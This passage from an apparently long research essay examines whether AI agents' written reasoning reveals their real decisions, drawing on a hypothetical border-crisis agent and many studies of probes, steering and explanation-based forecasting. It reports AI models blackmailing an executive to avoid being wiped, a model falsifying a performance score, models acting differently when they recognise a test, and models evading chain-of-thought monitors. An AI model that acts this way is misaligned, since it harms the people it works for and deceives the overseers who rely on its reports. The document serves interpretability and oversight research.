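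Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmailing texts from each of four open-weight reasoning models and resampled them 100 times per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and the outcome barely changed without their content. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. For a model that blackmailed Johnson half the time, a difference of that size would mean a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting extra sentences about survival also had almost no effect.

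The result is good evidence that an analyst shouldn't quote "My primary goal is survival" as the cause of the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about whether the model was trying to survive. The prompt always included the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation meant for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could respond to those directly, which would make its sentence about survival redundant. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and say that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role. An input test would be more informative, such as changing the emails so that the firm plans to keep Alex running.

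Planning sentences had a much larger effect, and Macar and colleagues infer that the decision results from spotting leverage and planning how to use it. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself. A typical planning sentence is a proposal to send an email threatening to reveal the affair, which is nearly the decision itself. The measure also counts only continuations in which the removed content never returns, and a text with no further plan to threaten Johnson will seldom end with a threat.

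### Tasks that need the writing

A more optimistic argument for relying on reasoning text is that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, its intermediate results have to appear in the text, where they can be read. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this argument. It distinguishes text that rationalises an answer from text that carries the computation, and reports that models needed substantial help to keep the second kind from revealing what they were doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using hints that were hard to decode. Dhoot and colleagues' results for hints that models had to work out in writing also support the argument.

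Macar and colleagues use the same argument to defend their null finding. They suggest that a model reasoning about a complicated scenario often has to state its goals to act on them, so a goal that makes no difference when stated is probably not important. But while a model may need several steps to work out that only Johnson can stop the wipe and that he has a secret, it needs none to prefer not to be wiped, so that preference could matter even if stating it makes no difference.

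An agent can probably pick one of four options in a border crisis without writing out its reasoning, but the crisis can include smaller tasks that do require writing, such as adding up forces from several tables or comparing an opponent's signals with its actions over fifteen turns. If Corland's agent writes that nine of Vesk's last ten threats were bluffs, and it can't work out that number without writing, it probably used the count in the text. But it may never write down how it weighs that count against the risk of war.

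Some of these smaller tasks have answers that an analyst can check. Payne's models had to forecast their opponent's next move, so a researcher could compare their forecasts with and without written reasoning. If they forecast just as well without it, they didn't need the writing for that task. The result would apply only to the model tested, because a more capable model may not need to write out steps that an earlier one did.

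### When asking for reasons changes the decision

*Why2Speak* measured how much reasoning changes an agent's decisions by running Qwen3-8B on the same group conversations with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning off | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Reasoning on | 23.2% | 57.9% |

Without reasoning, the model spoke almost every time. With reasoning, it was much more selective but missed more than half of the occasions when it should have spoken. The text it produced while reasoning can't explain why it spoke so often without reasoning.

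The direction of the effect differs between models. When the experimenters prompted GPT-5.1 to reason, its rate of unwanted interventions rose from 47 to 73 percent. Researchers therefore can't assume that prompting an agent to reason makes it more cautious.

This effect also interferes with text interventions. Cutting Qwen's reasoning in half changed 27.7 percent of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Nearly all the changes in these tests were towards speaking, which is what the model does with reasoning switched off. Much of the effect of cutting the text therefore came from disrupting the model's reasoning mode rather than from losing the second half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence that the content mattered, since keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions. An analyst who deletes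 reasons from Corland's passage should also run a version with irrelevant text of the same length.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) provides a second example. Agents sharing a limited resource voted on a fixed law to remove either themselves or another agent. Five models voted in matched cases with and without extended reasoning. When the law would remove the voter, reasoning changed 155 votes from no to yes and 44 from yes to no. When it would remove another agent, the counts were 97 and 80, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding a note about due process to the prompt lowered the effect of reasoning by 44 percentage points.

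The agents' stated reasons changed less than their votes. In 238 of the 252 cases where reasoning turned a no into a yes, the agent reported an ethical concern with both votes. When agents voted yes after reasoning, they mentioned harm about as often as when they had voted no, but they wrote more about necessity and trade-offs. Someone who only counted how many agents raised ethical concerns would have missed nearly all of these reversals.

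In a crisis simulation, comparing an agent's decisions with and without a required rationale takes little work once the inputs are on file. Suppose Corland's agent reinforces the border in 80 of 100 reruns when it has to give a rationale, and proposes talks in 70 of 100 when it doesn't have to. The rationales may accurately describe how it made the first 100 decisions. But if a ministry later drops the rationale to get faster answers, the agent will usually propose talks, and the reasons on file for reinforcing the border won't explain those decisions.

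## Comparing the text with the model's internal activity

Text interventions can show that a passage affected an agent's order, but not whether the agent leaned towards that order before it wrote anything. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such a leaning in the numbers the model computes as it runs.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model is a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about the model's behaviour from these activations.

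To build one for Corland, a researcher could write several hundred different briefings, run the agent on each, and save the activation at the last token before the agent starts to write. The simplest kind of probe takes the average activation $\mu$ for the briefings that led to a strike and subtracts the average for the rest:

$$w = \mu_{\text{strike}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

The result, $w$, is the direction from one group's average to the other's, and a new briefing scores highly if its activation points in a similar direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 3), $w$ would be (2, −2), and an activation of (4, 1) would suggest a strike.

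The researcher then tries the probe on new briefings. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen strike briefing higher than a randomly chosen non-strike briefing. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Always predicting the more common decision can produce high accuracy but not a high AUC.

A high AUC means that the activations contain information that predicts the decision, but the model may not use that information. If the strike briefings were also longer, for example, the probe might be detecting length. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the decision changes. Any large change to the activations can disrupt the model's output, so they also need to try adding a vector of the same size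 in a random direction.

### Predicting answers before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used both methods on five small models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probes used the activation at that final colon. For each task, the researchers built the probes from 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

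| Task | AUC, all five models | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | Gemma's accuracy without reasoning | Gemma's accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes had the most difficulty predicting the final answer on logic questions, where Gemma benefited most from writing out its reasoning. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, they could predict nearly every answer before the model wrote anything.

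One result suggests that the model's answer was predictable before it reasoned, but not yet decided. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUC rounds to 1.000, yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75.2 to 87.0 percent. Unless unreadable responses explain that gap, the model gave different answers to at least 59 of the 500 questions when it reasoned. The probe was predicting the answer the model reached after reasoning, which wasn't always the one it would have given immediately. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents a general concept such as "impossible" rather than "my answer is no". A model could start with that kind of clue and still need reasoning to turn it into an answer.

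### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the wrong answer at every token after the prompt. In every combination of model and task, this changed answers more effectively than pushing in a random direction. Random pushes also changed many answers, levelling off at around half, which is what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random pushes affected them less.

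The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without any push, it gave a true premise and correctly answered no, but when pushed towards yes, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which they call *non-entailment*. As the push became stronger, more of the texts had both faults.

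Cox and colleagues argue that when the written reasoning doesn't entail the answer, steering can't have worked only by changing the text. But they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly, as they acknowledge. In the Messi case, steering could have produced the false premise, which could then have produced the answer. The experiment shows that steering along this direction affects answers and that a model can write false claims to support an answer it is being steered towards. It doesn't show how often this happens without steering. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

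The Messi example is still a useful warning for anyone reading a crisis transcript. Corland's agent might write that Vesk has already crossed the river, contrary to the briefing, because the agent was leaning towards a strike. An analyst would naturally conclude instead that the misreading caused the strike.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, as the models wrote their traces. They estimated the answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the combined activations from all the text so far, they cut the trace short and asked the model to choose, and they had a judge model read the partial trace and name the answer it had indicated, if any.

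On MMLU-Redux, an exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the judge reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To compare the exams, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the judge's accuracy rose over the trace.

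| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Harder questions almost eliminated the difference for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved it for GPT-OSS. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that, on hard benchmarks, 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer last changed.

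Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but writes as if it were still working the answer out. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned one option a probability above 90 percent from the first step. This shows that the written reasoning did not reflect the model's confidence, but the reasons in it could still be the ones that made the model confident.

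### When later reasoning overturns an early leaning

Another of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows that later reasoning can matter even when the model leans towards an answer early. The question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A researcher who had looked only at the first 37 steps would probably have called the reasoning performative.

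Results on the anachronism questions support the same conclusion. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a version containing a misleading mistake, each of the five models changed more than half of the answers tested. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models usually gave the same answer without the written reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change an answer that was almost perfectly predictable in advance.

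Another problem with counting the tokens after the last change of answer is that the last change can be identified only in hindsight. Even a model that guessed at every step would have one. The text after it may be a check that could have changed the answer but happened to confirm it. In a more practical test, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95 percent confidence, which saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for the score, although an average can hide a few important reversals.

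Anyone can rerun a single briefing to check how far it settles the decision. The activation before the first written word is the same on every rerun, apart from rounding, so a probe at that point can't distinguish between the runs. If Corland's agent reinforces the border in 60 reruns and proposes talks in 40, the decision depends on which tokens are randomly selected in the written reasoning or in the order it then gives. If the agent reinforces the border every time, the briefing is enough to settle the decision, though perhaps only because it reliably leads to the same reasoning.

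Probe results can also reflect a word the model is about to write rather than a decision it has made. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, using the activation just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the candidate about to be named was correct 97 percent of the time, against 23 percent by chance. A probe for the final answer was correct 22 percent of the time, against 19 percent by chance. If Corland's agent is about to write "a strike would start the war", a probe that detects "strike" may be detecting only the upcoming word, not a decision to strike.

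The order reversed when Han and colleagues gave exam questions to Qwen3-8B and used a different kind of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. Several things differed between the two experiments, so the cause is unclear. Their attempt at steering failed a basic check because it changed none of 400 answers at the point where it should have worked best. They drew no conclusion from this failure, which may only mean that the steering method was poor.

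*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction for arithmetic. Probes could detect the carried digits while the model reasoned, but the answer it would have given if interrupted usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end.

### Words the model has not written

An ordinary probe looks for one thing that the researcher chose in advance. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a more open-ended method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word (strictly, each token) in the model's vocabulary, their *Jacobian lens* finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. It relies on an average over 1,000 prompts:

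$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the derivative measures how a small change to it would alter the last layer's activation at the same or a later token. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation and then the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. The researchers call the part of the activations made up of a few such directions the *J-space*, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

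Some of these words are unwritten steps towards an answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

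The same method shows that information can be readable in a model's internal activity without the model using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been readable during both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

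These results are partly reassuring for anyone checking reasoning text. Suppressing the J-space did much less damage to Sonnet's performance on maths problems when the model wrote out its working, probably because the steps were then on the page. When the researchers planted words in its activations and asked what it detected, it named the planted word in most trials, including one with "lightning". Models can therefore have some access to their own processing, although naming one word is much easier than explaining a decision.

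Other cases show what the text can leave out. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, the readout included "manipulation". In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything. In 71 percent of runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing the test was evidently one reason it had not attempted blackmail before. It probably also recognized the test in many of the runs where it didn't mention one, since the emails and the activations they produced were the same.

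A word in the readout still needs interpretation. If "strike" appeared while Corland's agent was reading its briefing, the word could refer to the agent's own plan or to what it expected Vesk to do. The lens also covers only single-token words, and the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space. An analyst can run an input test when an unexpected word appears, but can't treat a readout without unexpected words as proof that the text is complete.

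### Working without the weights

All these methods need the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't give to ordinary users. Anthropic could examine Claude because it has the weights, but outsiders would need the developers' help to examine the three models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. A developer could run an agreed test and share the results, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of prompts, layers and examples unless it let them check the work.

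Open-weight models are easier to study. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and an online demonstration on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Size can still be an obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

If an open model takes part in the simulated crisis from the start, researchers can apply all these methods to the agent whose decisions they want to explain. That is a good reason to include at least one open model in a simulation meant to study how AI systems reason.

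Studying an open model in place of a closed one is much less informative. It can show that a hidden influence or an early leaning is possible in a crisis like Corland's, and it can help researchers choose which features of the briefing to change when they test the closed model. But researchers can't use it to determine when GPT-5.2 settled on its strike in turn 19, even if the open model orders the same strike and gives similar reasons. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS differed on the same hard questions, although both are open reasoning models.

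Feeding GPT-5.2's saved rationale into an open model would produce activations that show how the open model processes that text, not how GPT-5.2 came to write it.

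## Testing whether stated reasons predict other decisions

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict a model's choices in changed versions of the situation. If Corland's agent reinforced the border because of the bridging equipment, someone who has read its reasons should be better at predicting what it will do when Vesk brings field kitchens instead. Measuring this doesn't require knowing the true cause of the original decision or seeing the model's activations, so the test works on closed models.

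### Forecasts with and without the reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. A forecaster, either a person or another model, sees the original situation, the agent's choice and a changed version of the situation, and predicts what the agent will choose in the changed version. The forecaster then reads the agent's reasons and predicts again. The difference in accuracy measures how much the reasons help. The first phase is essential because the original choice alone may be enough to predict the new one.

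Suppose an analyst writes 100 variations on the Corland briefing. The forecaster predicts 62 of the agent's choices correctly without its reasons and 74 with them, a gain of 12 percentage points. As a share of the 38 errors made without the reasons, the gain is

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.32.$$

The net figure doesn't show how many correct forecasts the reasons spoiled. For example, the reasons might have corrected 20 forecasts and spoiled 8. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call reasoning "actively helpful" when it corrects a forecast and "actively harmful" when it spoils one. If the reasons were equally likely to do either, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4 percent of the time.

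The analyst should also try a forecast that makes the same guess every time. If the agent reinforced the border in 70 of the 100 variations, always guessing "reinforce the border" would be right more often than the forecaster who hadn't seen the agent's reasons, and nearly as often as the one who had.

Good forecasts don't prove that the stated reasons are faithful. Suppose the agent follows the army chief, who recommends reinforcement whenever Vesk brings bridging equipment. Forecasts based on a passage about bridges will then be accurate except in variations where the chief ignores the equipment or recommends reinforcement without it. The test can therefore expose a false reason only if the analyst includes variations in which that reason and the likely alternatives predict different decisions.

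### Pork in Casablanca

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, first applied this idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it was not hard to find there.

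The main measure was *precision*, the share of related questions on which the reader's inference matched the model's answer, counting only questions that the explanation seemed to settle. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it, so an analyst can't assume that prompting a model to explain its reasoning first will give better predictions.

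Precision also had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanation. Disagreement between raters can't account for this, since their plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by reading.

Both models are now obsolete. The study also had no forecasts made from the answer alone, so its figures don't show how much of the roughly 80 percent came from the explanations.

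### Do explanations help with newer models?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison and got a more encouraging result. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both of which also played in Payne's nuclear crises. The models chose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was about to leave. For most of these tasks, the changed situation was another case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five models made the forecasts, and four of them were also among the 18.

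Explanations made every model easier to predict, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and removed 11 to 37 percent of the errors that the forecasters made without them.

Some of this gain came from correcting one error: without an explanation, the forecasters too often expected a changed case to get a changed answer. The forecaster Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20 percent after reading the explanation. A forecaster that always predicted no change would never make this error. Stronger forecasters made it less often and gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

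Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9 percent of errors, and the substitutes removed 31.7 percent. The advantage was smaller for the other four families, and in every family the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but a model's explanation also reflects its general beliefs about heart disease, which affect its other answers too.

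People seem to benefit less from a model's explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The explanations barely improved their accuracy, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An official who reads an agent's reasons may likewise feel much better informed without being any better at predicting what the agent will do.

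| Forecaster | Model forecast | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Five models, average (Mayne and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (Mayne and colleagues) | All 18 models | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (Mayne and colleagues) | All 18 models | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| 28 people (Hong and Roth) | GPT-4 | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth's judge models gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. But the judges could decline to guess, and the weaker one scored only 40.5 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw the explanations. Part of its gain may have come from declining less often once it saw them.

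Hase and Potts set a harder test. They kept only follow-up questions on which the forecasting model and the model it was forecasting disagreed about the right answer, so the forecaster couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. On two sets of questions, about logic and justice, reading GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning improved the forecasts by about 1.5 points. After they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write reasoning that helps forecasters, reading it improved the forecasts by 2.4 and 3 points.

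The training worked much better for planted hints. On the logic questions, the share of hint-driven answers that a monitoring model could identify from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 percent. But training the model to disclose hints didn't make its reasoning a better predictor of its answers to ordinary related questions. Evidence that a model now discloses hints therefore doesn't show that its stated reasons will predict its other decisions, such as what it does in a border crisis.

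### Explanations that mislead

In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7 percent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Under its stated principle, it would have let the car continue again, while an unstated preference for sparing women fits both choices.

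Moral dilemmas of this kind produced the worst results of the seven datasets. Explanations removed only 6 percent of forecasting errors on the dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on diabetes cases. They made forecasts of Gemma 3 12B's moral choices worse. Crisis decisions also involve lives and principles, so the results for the dilemmas probably apply to them better than the results for the medical cases do.

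Hong and Roth's volunteers gave written reasons for their guesses, which show why some of them abandoned correct ones. One volunteer had read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. Volunteers in such cases were persuaded by a detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Labelled rules of the kind Wang required from poker agents might therefore help forecasters too. A forecaster can learn much more about the next turn from a rule such as "Strike above 0.60" than from a paragraph about Vesk's intentions.

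Explanations of unusual behaviour may not help predict a model's other decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested open-ended prompts on which models had behaved oddly or made mistakes. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five forecasters, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After training, the explanations helped the weak forecasters but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong. This is worrying for crisis research, where surprising decisions most need explaining.

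Some changes to a situation also affect decisions more than others. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary, describes another simulated crisis in which the players at first set their own agendas. In those rounds, the models found ways to avoid escalation, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms. A forecaster who had read only the reasoning from the earlier rounds would probably have expected restraint again. If officials might give an agent new objectives, the analyst should include changed objectives among the variations.

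### How often the same briefing leads to the same choice

If an agent's choice varies between reruns of an identical briefing, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for Qwen3-32B. A forecaster who always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 78 percent of the errors. Using the model's explanations removed 36 percent, a little under half of what was possible. They never found a statement in any model's explanation that its answer might have been different. In the Corland example, if perfect knowledge of the agent's tendencies would produce 85 correct forecasts out of 100, the gain of 12 is out of a possible 23, not 38.

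Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, studied repeatability without a fixed menu of actions. They gave models a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked for advice to the president in free text. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded. In each simulation they collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.0 and compared all 190 pairs:

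$$\text{inconsistency} = \text{average of } \big[1 - \text{BERTScore}(a_i, a_j)\big]$$

BERTScore turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, matches it to the most similar token in the other text, and combines the similarities into one score. Inconsistency is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

To check the measure, Shrivastava and colleagues had a model edit answers to general questions. The average inconsistency was 0.08 when the model swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when it rearranged the sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the wording similar. The researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. In the crisis, all five models scored above 0.25.

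However, the score is a poor measure of how far apart two decisions are. Two GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73 both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and precautions against a clash, but one withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other spent $200 million on automated defences and authorised flares and sound cannons. These decisions do differ, but the pair scored about twice as high as texts whose meaning had been deliberately changed. Two orders that differ only in the word "not" might count as consistent.

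The abstract also overstates one result. According to the abstract, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can cause more inconsistency than random sampling in most of the models. In the detailed results, rewording at temperature 0 caused about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at temperature 0.2, and less for GPT-4. Higher temperatures caused more inconsistency than rewording did. Naming a different crisis or giving the model a different role had an effect comparable to a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, but such changes might justify different advice. These comparisons leave out Claude. Setting the temperature to 0 still won't make the advice repeatable, because officials will word their questions differently.

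Newer models' answers still vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

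| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

A model can choose fairly consistently and still have an agreement rate of only 43 percent. An option that it picks 85 percent of the time will come up in all five runs only 44 percent of the time, because $0.85^5 \approx 0.44$. But if every prompt had such a favourite, at least four runs would agree on about 84 percent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 percent. Some prompts must therefore be much closer calls, and a single run is most misleading on those. For DeepSeek, 78 percent of the nuclear choices came from prompts on which it also chose a non-nuclear option. Anyone who quotes the reasoning behind one of those choices should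 also report the runs that went the other way. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the one that most often chose to use nuclear weapons, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers, so consistency isn't a sign of restraint.

An analyst can establish that a condition, such as a deadline, makes strikes more likely without being able to predict any particular strike. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the experimental conditions affected how often wars started in much the same way across models with very different levels of aggression, and leaving out any one model didn't change the main result.

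### When reasons and choices vary separately

Suppose Corland's agent receives the same briefing 100 times. It reinforces the border in 52 runs and proposes talks in 48. It gives the bridging equipment as a reason in 96 runs, equally often with both orders. The equipment may still matter, perhaps because it stops the agent from settling for a protest, but it doesn't explain why a particular run ended in reinforcement instead of talks. The analyst should report the split and not quote the equipment as the reason for either order. Resampling from different sentences might show where the runs diverge, although the final choice may be due to chance.

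Now suppose that the agent reinforces the border 97 times, but relies on the bridging equipment in 40 passages, the army chief's advice in 35 and the fear of looking weak in the rest. A forecaster can predict the order for this briefing without knowing the reasons, but predicting what would change the order is harder. Each passage may report one of several real influences, or something in the briefing that no passage mentions may determine the order. A forecaster who had read only a passage about the bridging equipment might expect talks once Vesk sent the equipment home, and could easily be wrong if the army chief's advice was enough by itself.

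The analyst can collect the reasons given in all 100 passages and test them, separately and together, by changing the briefing so that they no longer apply. If the agent still reinforces the border when none of the reasons apply, its order is dependable for the original briefing, but its stated reasons don't predict when it would do something else.

Counting reasons this way requires someone to label them by their content. Shrivastava and colleagues' similarity score would be a poor substitute, because two different arguments about bridges could score as a change of reason.

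## Reducing one long run to its main decisions

Someone could read one of Payne's simulated crises in about two and a half hours. Agents that work with tools for days write much more. One run described below produced about 13 million tokens, which is nearly 20,000 pages at three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words a page. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 16 working weeks.

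We have to find an agent's decisions in a long run before we can test the reasons it gives for them. A list of decisions with links to the transcript is easier to check than a summary of the run, because a reader can look up each entry and dispute it.

### From events to decisions

Suppose a longer version of the Corland crisis lasts 600 turns, and the agent playing the president can delegate work to aides, which are also agents. The analyst first puts the president's outputs, the aides' reports, the briefings and the orders in one numbered sequence of turns. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for reading long runs, does this by giving each model output its own number. The numbers record the order of the outputs but not the time between them, and they may not show which of two agents working in parallel acted first.

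Next, the analyst marks the events that the software recorded, including orders, messages from human operators, and *context compactions*, in which the software shortens an agent's working text to make room for more. These events should go in first because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

The analyst then divides the run into phases, such as gathering intelligence or planning an attack. Phases help a reader navigate the run, but they describe activities, and a decision can fall in the middle of one. The analyst finds decisions by looking for turns where the agent adopted or dropped a plan, rejected an option it had considered, or did something it couldn't undo. A program can find many of these turns by comparing each order with the one before it. It will miss rejected options because they produce no order, so a person or a judge model has to look for those in the text.

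Each entry also needs the reason the agent gave, in the agent's own words, and a link to the passage. Part of the list for Corland might look like this:

| Turn | Chosen action | Option rejected | Stated reason | Source |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Prepare a strike on the bridges | More talks | "Vesk's engineers have started work" | President's reasoning, turn 212 |
| 231 | Cancel the strike | Strike at dawn | None | Order, turn 231 |
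| 260 | Propose talks | Blockade the river | "A blockade would need the allied fleet" | Aide's report, turn 258 |

The reason for rejecting the blockade comes from an aide, so it may not have been the president's reason. The cancellation has no stated reason, so that entry should stay blank. Suppose the software had compacted the president's context at turn 230, just before the cancellation at turn 231. The president might have changed its mind, or it might have lost the text that explained why it wanted the strike. The list can show the compaction next to the cancellation, but we would have to rerun turn 231 several times with the full text restored to find out whether one caused the other.

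### What summaries, labels and searches miss

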